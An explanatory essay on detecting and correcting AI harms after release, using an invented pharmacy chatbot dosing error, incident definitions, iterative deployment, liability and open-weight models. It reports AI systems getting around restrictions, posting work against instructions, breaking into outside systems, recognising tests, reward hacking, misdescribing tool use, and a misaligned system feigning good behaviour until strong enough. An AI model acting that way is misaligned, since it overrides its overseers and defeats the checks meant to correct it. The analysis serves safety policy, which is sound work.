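# Correcting AI Harms After Release: Harm Thresholds, Monitoring Signals and the Duty to Act

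## The chain from harm to remedy

Post-release correction of AI harm means finding, reporting and repairing the damage that AI systems do once people are using them. Developers, the businesses that buy from them, regulators, courts and injured people all take part. It matters because companies release many AI systems before anyone knows what harm they will cause and expect to fix problems as they appear, an approach called deploy-first. Under the alternative, pre-release approval, nobody may release a system until its maker has satisfied a regulator or other assessor that it is safe.

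Medicines follow the approval model, in which a company tests a new drug, often for years, and may sell it only once a regulator has accepted the results. Ordinary software is released first, and the company patches it after users and researchers find flaws. In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, the security writer Bruce Schneier attributes the difference to how much harm failures do. People accept slow and expensive testing for drugs, buildings and aircraft because failures kill, whereas software faults have mostly done little damage. Changing one line of code in a certified aeroplane, for example, can cost a million dollars and take a year. A chatbot that answers medical questions fits neither model well, because its maker can alter it overnight, like any online program, but its errors can injure people, as a bad drug can.

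Products can still need correction after approval. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of drugs across the whole population. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no safety policy, however well designed, will prevent every serious harm. A deploy-first approach depends more on monitoring and repair after release, because they have to find and fix much of what an examiner might otherwise have caught.

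### What counts as an incident

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

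- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. The system need not malfunction in either case. Deliberate misuse also counts, so the definition covers the $25.6 million scam that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists among recent harms.

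The OECD classifies a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. When a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the event is a hazard if a pharmacist stops the patient from taking it, and an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill.

Some public collections of cases define incidents more broadly than the OECD does. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and the AIAAIC Repository also includes events that only might cause harm. The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, "serious incident", which, like the OECD's definition, requires that harm has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and lists the boundary between incident and near miss as an unresolved question.

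The broad definition creates more work for the people who file reports and the officials who read them. But near misses are especially useful under deploy-first because they expose faults before anyone is harmed. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found no binding AI framework that requires anyone even to report near misses.

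It is also hard to decide how much proof of harm a record needs, as the database's word "alleged" suggests. In May 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over his fatal overdose. The entry in the OECD's own news-based monitor, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), rests on the parents' allegations about the chatbot's part in the death. A monitor that records such claims before a verdict will include some that turn out to be wrong, but waiting could mean missing years of warnings.

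Rules also differ on what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. It counts separate occurrences separately, even when they are of the same kind, so if one fault injures forty patients on forty occasions, that makes forty incidents. Under the OECD's phrase "series of events", those injuries could count as one serious incident. Perset and Aranda chose that wording partly so that small incidents could add up.

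The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. EU law calls the developer a "provider", though the match is not exact. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, a company that has a system built for it and markets it under its own name is also a provider. A pharmacy chain with its own branded chatbot could therefore be the provider of the chatbot, while the firm that trained the underlying model is the provider of that model.

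Exposure, finally, is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call it "the opportunity for harm to occur". They warn that a bare count of incidents mixes up three things: how readily people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends 10 dangerous doses in a year in which people ask it a million dosing questions, and 20 the next year, when they ask four million. The count doubles, but the rate falls from 10 per million questions to 5. The rate should be calculated per dosing question, not per conversation, because many conversations have nothing to do with doses.

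### One wrong dose

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain's website offers a chatbot that runs on an outside developer's model. A father asks how much paracetamol to give his daughter, who weighs 26 pounds, or about 12 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, she should get roughly 180 milligrams. The chatbot treats the 26 as kilograms and answers 390 milligrams. He gives her that amount four times a day for three days, and she goes into hospital with liver damage.

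If everything works, the rest goes as follows. The harm leaves a trace in the pharmacy's conversation logs and in the hospital's blood tests. The father complains, and a pharmacist reads his complaint alongside the log. The pharmacy's safety team judges that the child's hospitalization crosses its threshold for action and tells the developer, as well as the authorities if the law requires it. A manager decides that the chatbot must stop giving doses by weight. Engineers make the change and check that it holds. The family receives compensation.

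That makes seven steps after the injury, and a failure at any one of them can leave the harm without a full remedy. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work in only 48% of cases.

If the pharmacy deletes its chatbot's conversations every night, the hospital sees only an overdose and what looks like a careless parent, and nobody has reason to suspect the chatbot. More often, the evidence exists but is split between the chatbot's log, which shows an ordinary-looking answer, and the hospital file, which describes a sick child but doesn't mention a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues describe the same split in a class of more serious cases, such as help with weapons, where the developer can see the triggering event but not the harm, which happens outside its systems, and those who could assess the harm cannot see the event. Stein and Dunlop divide the relevant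 information among four groups: the companies that host models, the businesses that build applications on them, the users, and the people affected by the results.

The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports the case of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025. ChatGPT helped her cut her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams towards zero, and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors called the reduction unsafe. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents have sued OpenAI. With so many messages on record, a shortage of data can hardly have been the weak point, but such a record is useful only if a person or program searches it for the right signs.

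Software can do part of that monitoring, but people still catch much that it misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were operational failures, which engineers have good reason to watch for and which tend to show up on a dashboard. A plausible wrong dose looks like any other answer, so automated monitors would probably do no better at catching it. In the invented case, the pharmacy learns of the fault only because the father connects the illness with the chatbot and complains.

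The safety team then has to judge whether one child in hospital is the first sign of a widespread fault or the result of a father misreading the screen. Without a threshold, the team has to argue the point from scratch. A threshold in words alone may not help much. Gomez and colleagues observe that the AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" depends on a measure of seriousness that developers do not have. They tried out an eight-part set of criteria for escalating incidents on ten cases and concluded that such criteria depend on data about what happened and agreed definitions of what counts as harm. For example, if the pharmacy has no category for "dose too high, no injury yet", it cannot count such answers, so no threshold for them can ever be reached.

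Even if the team concludes that something is wrong, it might fix its own chatbot and tell no one. The same model would then keep mistaking pounds for kilograms in every other product that uses it. Legal reporting duties exist partly to prevent this, but they cover only some harms and some companies.

Reporting a harm does not ensure that anyone decides what to do about it. The OECD followed its definitions with a form of 29 criteria for describing an incident, but Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) state in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that it offers no guidance on what to do after one. According to Stein and Dunlop, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions. Those able to act may also lack a motive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts AI safety with conventional computer security, where an attacker harms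 the system's operator. That operator has its own reasons to fix the vulnerability. In the pharmacy example, the harm falls on a child rather than on the pharmacy or the developer, and both would lose business by switching off a popular feature.

A decision then has to take effect in the system people are using. Schneier breaks software repair into three steps: someone reports the flaw, the maker issues a patch, and users install it. The credit agency Equifax failed at the last step in 2017, when hackers got in through a flaw whose patch had been available for two months. Installing patches is easier when the maker has central control. Tesla can update its cars overnight, whereas Chrysler had to post a USB drive to the owners of 1.4 million vehicles. A developer can similarly update a chatbot that runs on its own servers. A deployer that runs its own copy of the model, or has stayed on an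 older version, is closer to Equifax's position because it has to make the change itself.

The repair protects the next child but does nothing for the girl in hospital. She needs compensation, and to get it her family must show what the chatbot told them and that the advice caused the injury. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that the complaint in that suit claims ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day of the overdose. A claim that specific is hard to prove without a record of the conversation. So a pharmacy that deletes its logs fails to notice the fault and also makes it harder for the family to get redress.

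### Five things to settle before release

Nobody can arrange in advance for a father to complain. But five parts of the chain are decisions that someone can take before release, and they are harder to take honestly afterwards. Once a child is in hospital, the people deciding how much harm is too much also know what each answer will cost them. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the decisions might look like this:

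1. The harm threshold: the kind and amount of harm, or risk of harm, at which a defined response becomes due. The pharmacy could choose one hospital admission, or more than five doses above the safe maximum per million dosing questions. The second figure means nothing unless the pharmacy also counts dosing questions. Fixing a threshold in advance does not mean fixing it for good, and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to provide for changing both the number and the thing it measures.
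2. The monitored signal: what the company will watch in order to know whether harm is near the threshold. Here it could be a daily automatic check of every dose the chatbot gives against a standard table, plus every complaint that mentions illness.
3. The reporting trigger: the condition that obliges someone to notify an authority, and the deadline. It is easy to confuse with the threshold, but the threshold governs when to act and the trigger governs when to tell. A company may have to report an injury while it is still working out what to change. The pharmacy would want a matching rule for warning the developer, say within 24 hours.
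4. The responsible person. Stein and Dunlop call for a senior member of staff, with a dedicated support team, who answers for risk after release. In the pharmacy this would be a named manager with the power to switch off dosing answers on a Saturday night without first asking the sales department.
5. The available remedy, which has to exist before anyone needs it. For the system, that means a tested switch that disables dosing answers, an earlier version to go back to, and a way to take the whole chatbot out of service. For the family, it means preserved logs and money set aside, or insurance, to pay for the injury.

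## The case for releasing first and correcting later

The pharmacy could avoid most of these preparations by keeping its chatbot off the website until an assessor found it safe. Supporters of deploy-first think that would usually be a mistake. Their reasons come from statistics, the history of technology and the economics of law, and some of these reasons support only a very cautious release.

### Harms too rare to test for

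Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous error once in a million uses. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss the error is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. If people then use the chatbot a billion times a day, it will make the error about 1,000 times a day.

If n tests produce no cases of a harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. When a harm occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three, which drug-safety specialists use for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

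For 10,000 tests without an error, the ceiling on the error rate is 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 errors a day at a billion daily uses. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million would take three million clean tests. Even then, the result depends on whether the people checking the answers can recognize errors. A checker who doesn't know the right dose for a small child could accept an incorrect answer of 390 milligrams. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

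Testers do not have to pick questions at random, but they can target only the faults that somebody has thought of. Someone who suspects that the chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms, for example, can type in a hundred weights and find the fault in an afternoon.

Developers have also begun to simulate releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an older model, deleting the last answer and having the new model answer instead. Another model then grades the answers to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI acknowledges that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would appear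 almost 5,000 times.

Some forecasts were also much worse than the median. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report predicting 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 responses and later finding 35.2. In these cases, the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

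The rehearsal also needs conversations from an earlier release, which strengthens the case for releasing first. Outsiders can use a public collection of chats instead, but the results are less accurate: OpenAI measured an average error factor of 2.44 with public chats and 1.75 with its own recent data. The weakness of conventional tests is that models recognise them. GPT-5.2 classified almost all the tasks in some conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass and still cause harm in use.

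Some harms will show up only in use, but finding them need not mean exposing everyone. An error that occurs once in a million uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million uses, which take under five minutes at a billion uses a day. Releasing the chatbot to a random 1% of users would produce about ten cases a day instead of 1,000. A developer that cannot recognise the error in ten cases should not count on recognising it in 1,000. Developers learn more from a wider release mainly when the harm is even rarer, or when it affects a kind of user whom the small group barely includes.

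### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of releasing first and correcting later "iterative deployment". In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. At the time, it expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across mental work generally, to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of steps, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safer.

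Besides giving people the benefits of AI, the policy is meant to help developers learn how people use and misuse their systems and to give society time to adapt. If students start using a mediocre essay-writing program this year, for example, their school can change its exams before a better one arrives.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in that statement. He also argued that the statement inclines OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious complaint because testing can rarely produce such evidence of a one-in-a-million fault, so a company that demanded it would nearly always release.

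OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) sets out a stricter version of this case. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got around its restrictions in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that testing needs to be combined with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

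This is good but narrow evidence for iterative deployment, because the users were employees and the company was monitoring the model and could switch it off. Even so, the model posted some of its work on a public website against instructions. A release to hundreds of millions of people would have revealed the same problem but caused much more harm.

Altman has since defended the policy in broader terms. He told the DealBook Summit on 18 November that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had earlier gone out of control and broken into the systems of several companies and into government systems. Altman described these events as lessons. They probably were, but the organisations affected had not agreed to be part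 of them.

Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added a limit, arguing for continuing to build smarter AI while restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as adding that the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" and as people's own abilities grow. On the same day, Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular security incident.

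The claim about adaptation is weaker than the claim about learning, because it depends on how fast the steps come. The OpenAI Foundation says that societies had millennia to make fire safe and decades for electricity, but have only years for AI. In a statement on AI progress, OpenAI considers a future in which superintelligence spreads so fast that society struggles to adapt in the "normal way" and ordinary regulation could not do much. For example, if a school takes a year to rewrite its exams and a better model arrives every few months, the new exams will be designed for an outdated model.

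### The drug-maker objection

In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagined a drug company, XPharma, that announces it will handle its new drug's safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment". He argued that nobody would take this seriously. Before approval, a drug maker has to run trials in several phases, under controlled conditions, on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wants AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

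One answer is that drug regulation relies on later correction too. By the rule of three, even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one in 1,000 patients. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third of the new medicines approved in 2001–2010 later needed significant safety action. The share is higher for drugs that reach the market early. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, and two were withdrawals from the market.

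These figures support releasing first less than they seem to. The drugs had already been through trials, so the later corrections supplemented testing rather than replacing it. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* also cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems afterwards, as one would expect if less evidence before release leaves more to correct later. The extra problems may still be acceptable for a cancer patient with no other treatment, but they are hard to justify for a customer who could have asked the pharmacist.

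A better answer is that AI systems change too quickly for drug-style trials, since a developer would replace the model several times before a trial lasting several years had finished. That is a reason to shorten the trials, but hardly a reason to skip the volunteers. OpenAI's procedure of July 2026, with a small group of users, close observation and a pause when something went wrong, already looks rather like an early trial phase. It still differs from Mizrahi's proposal in whether the first users know they are taking part in a test, and in who decides when to let more people in. Under iterative deployment the company makes that decision, whereas a regulator makes it for a drug.

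In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that a finished model's behaviour under test is a poor guide to what it will do in use, so an approval examination could give false reassurance. He also argues that advanced AI can do harm while its makers are still developing and testing it. The July case supports this second point. The model was not yet available to the public, so a regulator who examined only public releases would have had no reason to look at it.

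### The risk of regulating too early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, builds on the first half of this dilemma in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that governments should allow new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and should deal with problems as they arise. This puts the burden of proof on critics, whereas Mizrahi puts it on the company. Thierer believes that rules written before anyone knows the harms guard against imagined dangers and prevent benefits that nobody has foreseen.

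This argument has some force for AI, since a rule written for one generation of models can be out of date by the next. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, adds that mistakes in law are hard to undo. A company can revise its safety policy as often as it likes, but every change to a statute means another political battle, and an agency's power is hard to take away once it exists. He suggests treating safety policies like products, by publishing an imperfect version early and improving it in use. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

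But the second half of Collingridge's dilemma counts against waiting, because products get locked in as well as rules. After two years, the pharmacy may have cut its telephone advice line, and its customers may have stopped asking pharmacists about doses. Switching off the chatbot would then also do some harm. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can reverse easily, which supports having a tested off switch more than it supports leaving developers alone.

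In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Ziosi, Singer and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early risks entrenching policies that don't work, and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious risks. They examine SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, which is meant to avoid the dilemma by regulating information first. Companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

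This is a good reply to Thierer, because a duty to record and report harm is much less likely to become a serious mistake than a ban or a technical standard. If the harm turns out to be large, the state has the evidence it needs for a stricter rule, and if it turns out to be small, the duty has only created some unnecessary paperwork. Someone still has to act on the evidence, and Karnofsky's point about political battles applies to the stricter rule as much as to the first one.

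### Liability instead of prior rules

A government could also leave safety to the courts. If companies must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and no official has to tell them how. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when this works.

In a simplified version of his reasoning, a company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of a harm that would cost h. Society is best off when the total, x + p(x)h, is as low as possible. A company that always pays for the harm in full faces that same total, so it chooses the right amount of care. If victims win compensation only a fraction q of the time, and the company can pay at most y, the total it faces is x + q·p(x)·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y.

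Suppose a safeguard that costs $50,000 a year would remove a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying, and a company with full liability will buy it. If only a quarter of such cases end in payment, the company's expected bill falls to $25,000 a year, and it does better to take the risk. The same is true if every case ends in payment but the company has only $2 million, because its expected bill is then $20,000 a year.

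Shavell compares the two systems on four conditions. AI developers do well on some of them and badly on others.

- *Who knows the risk.* Liability works better when the company understands the danger better than a regulator would. AI developers usually do, since they have the models, the staff and the usage data. Their advantage has limits, as the forecast that was 21 times too low illustrates. A deployer such as the pharmacy may know little about the model it has bought.
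- *Whether the injurer can pay.* OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds a stake in the company worth at least $30 billion, according to 凤凰网, so a company of that size could pay for a great many overdoses. A start-up with a popular health app may have almost nothing, and no company could pay for a pandemic.
- *Whether a suit will be brought.* Shavell expected injurers to escape when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. AI harm is often all of these. If a chatbot costs a million people $40 each, the total is $40 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $40. Group actions help only if the victims know what happened to them.
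- *Administrative cost.* Courts spend money only after someone has been hurt and has sued, while a regulator has to examine harmless products too. This favours liability for the thousands of small applications built on AI models. It matters much less for the few most advanced models, where there is little to inspect and a great deal at stake.

The case for relying on liability alone is weakest on the third condition. A developer that expects few of its victims to trace their injuries has a reason to underspend on safety, however rich it is. Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone and that societies often do best to combine them. For AI, regulation could usefully support liability by requiring companies to keep the conversation logs that injured people need as proof. Karnofsky's options for lawmakers similarly include statutes that define which suits people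 can bring and leave courts to judge each case.

### The cost of delay

The last argument is that waiting also does harm. If a chatbot catches dangerous drug combinations that busy doctors miss, some people it could have saved will die each month that a regulator spends examining it. This is why drug regulators have faster approval routes for promising medicines.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman said in October that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

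Whether it is better to release first and correct later depends on how much harm the product prevents and how much it causes. Imagine a medical chatbot that prevents 200 deaths a year and causes 20. Delaying its release by six months for more testing would lead to 100 deaths it could have prevented and avoid 10 it would have caused, a net loss of 90 lives. If the testing permanently halved the chatbot's errors, it would save 10 lives a year and take nine years to make up the loss, by which time the model would be long out of use. If the chatbot instead prevented only 20 deaths a year and caused 20, the delay would cause no net loss of life, and any improvement would be a gain. A developer that relies on this argument should have to estimate both figures for its own product, because the benefits of AI in general don't show that a particular chatbot should be released now.

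Comparing total benefits with total harms also leaves out who receives the benefits and who suffers the harms. Users gain from early release when the advice is good. The developer gains revenue, a lead over its competitors and conversations it can use to test its next model. Some of the harm falls on users who chose to take the risk, and an adult who asks a chatbot about his own headache can reasonably make that choice. But the girl in the pharmacy example never used the chatbot, and the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into had not agreed to any experiment. Altman's appeal to freedom does little to justify putting them at risk, because they did not choose it. They have a stronger claim than users who accepted the risk, both to protection beforehand and to compensation when that protection fails.

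## Which harms can be corrected after release

Harm can be corrected after release when someone can see it, it builds slowly enough to interrupt, the people affected can recover or be fully compensated, and somebody can still change the system that caused it. A billing chatbot that overcharges customers by $5 meets all four conditions. The error shows up on bank statements, and the company can switch the chatbot off the same day and send refunds. Harm from a pharmacy chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a child is harder to correct, because the wrong dose looks like any other answer and the child may suffer lasting damage before anyone suspects the cause.

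### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula shows how these conditions interact:

expected irreparable loss = probability of a defect × harm accumulated before correction × share of the harm that nobody can repair

In an invented example, a new health chatbot has a 10% chance of a defect that injures 20 people a day. The company would take 10 days to detect the problem, decide what to do and fix it. By then the defect would have injured 200 people, half of them permanently. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100, or 10 permanent injuries, but the actual number would be either 0 or 100.

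Now suppose that the number of injuries doubles each day, from 20 on the first day to 10,240 on the tenth. The total before correction is 20 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or 20,460, and the expected loss rises to about 1,023.

| Daily injuries, starting at 20 | Days to correct | Injuries if the defect exists | Expected permanent injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Steady | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Doubling every week | 10 | about 325 | about 16 |
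| Doubling every day | 5 | 620 | 31 |
| Doubling every day | 10 | 20,460 | 1,023 |

When injuries occur at a steady rate, a company has to respond twice as fast to halve the loss. If they double every day, responding in nine days instead of ten is enough, and this has the same benefit as halving the chance of a defect. Harm cannot double every day for long because the chatbot would run out of users, but it can grow very fast for a while, for example when criminals copy a scam that works or when one AI agent passes a bad instruction to others. Ordinary user growth matters much less, as the row for weekly doubling suggests.

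The delay in correcting a harm starts when the damage begins, which may be long before anyone notices it. If 20 people were injured each day and symptoms took 60 days to appear, about 1,200 people would already be injured when the first of them felt ill. If the company took ten more days to respond, the total would reach 1,400 and the expected loss would reach 70, even though the daily number of injuries never rose.

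### Death and other permanent harm

If ChatGPT's advice contributed to Bowen Wan's death, as her parents allege, no later version can undo that, and money can only help the people she left behind. Other losses are permanent too. A company cannot make strangers forget a patient's leaked medical records, or recover a family's photographs after an agent deletes the only copy.

The unrepairable share in the formula is 100% for deaths, so a company can reduce the loss only by having fewer defects, exposing fewer people or responding sooner. Releasing first can still be acceptable, since societies allow cars and medicines that sometimes kill.

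For many injuries, the share that becomes permanent depends on how quickly they are treated. Doctors can usually prevent lasting liver damage from paracetamol if they treat the overdose early. If a prompt warning to customers cut the permanent share from a half to a tenth, the expected loss in the steady ten-day case would fall from 10 to 2, even with the same number of overdoses. The pharmacy should therefore warn parents as soon as it seriously suspects a fault, even if its engineers have not yet found the cause.

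### Faults that correction hides

Some faults survive correction because the people rating a chatbot's answers can't recognise them. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives 100 harmful answers a day, of which raters can recognise 80. Retraining on their ratings might remove all 80. No known errors would remain, but the chatbot would still give 20 harmful answers a day.

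Patients would still be much safer than before. But the pharmacy might take the zero as proof that the chatbot is safe and offer it to twice as many people, which would bring harmful answers back up to 40 a day. Training can also turn visible errors into hidden ones. If raters mark down hesitant answers, the chatbot may learn to give a wrong dose confidently instead of an obviously confused reply.

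Staff can have the same effect on a company's records. A manager who earns a bonus for fewer complaints can fix the chatbot, but it is usually cheaper to make the complaint form harder to find.

How serious this problem is depends on how many faults the usual checks miss. A company can estimate that number only with a separate check that it does not use for correction. The pharmacy could ask pharmacists to work out a random sample of doses from scratch and keep the results from the people who train the model. If the sample still contains errors after complaints have stopped, the lack of complaints did not show that the model was fixed.

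Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for catching and fixing misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Once a model appears sound, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning appears, they look for the cause again. Anthropic gives a small example from Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions found reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score on a coding task without doing the task properly, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

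A developer who keeps training models until one passes the tests may end up with a misaligned model that passed by chance. Suppose sound models always pass and the tests catch 95% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a sound model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty produces a sound model, the figure is 49%. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to trust the eventual pass less.

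That calculation treats every attempt as independent. In practice the developer changes the training in response to the tests, which can favour models that are good at evading those particular tests. Anthropic acknowledges this. It has not measured how many repeats are safe, but it thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed checks might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage, while a handful of repeats could be too many with only two or three checks. It sensibly proposes using half a dozen largely independent methods, treating the cause as well as the symptom, and having a team build deliberately misaligned models to see whether the checks catch them. But Anthropic expects the approach to become unreliable for systems that reason far better than people, because they might find ways round the checks that no human tester would think of.

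### Models that nobody can recall

Correction also requires that someone can still change the system. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it behaves. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, run and alter.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it directly and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' data to another company. But the developer gives up the means of correcting it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and a developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Businesses that build on the model also inherit its flaws.

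*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from a single website. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, and it cannot monitor how people use their copies. Users can switch off any safety filter that comes with such a model, and people have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

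The loss formula shows that even a few old copies can matter a lot. In the earlier example, a defect injures 20 people a day. If 90% of use moves to a corrected version after 10 days and the rest never does, the old copies go on injuring two people a day. Over the rest of the year that adds 710 injuries, more than three times the 200 before the fix. Deliberate misuse is worse, because the people who keep the old version are likely to be the ones who want the defect.

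The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies mostly on precautions taken before release. It would allow full release only if the risk is acceptable both for the original model and for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. If the danger becomes clear only after release, the model stays in circulation, and protection has to come from elsewhere in society. For example, if a model helped people make a dangerous virus, firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more strictly, which may help.

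Developers can argue that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's August 2025 results on a test of practical biological know-how that could help someone cause harm. gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would probably have kept little from a determined attacker. But every developer can use this argument in turn. Each release then seems to add little risk compared with the last, while the best open models become steadily more dangerous and nobody can recall them.

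### Harm that allows no second try

The most extreme case is a system that can stop people from correcting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will at some point be able to overpower humanity if they try.
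2. Before then, developers can test their methods only on systems that cannot.
3. A misaligned system does better by behaving well while it is too weak to win, so good behaviour in those tests says little about what it will do later.
4. If it then succeeds, nobody is left in a position to fix the mistake.

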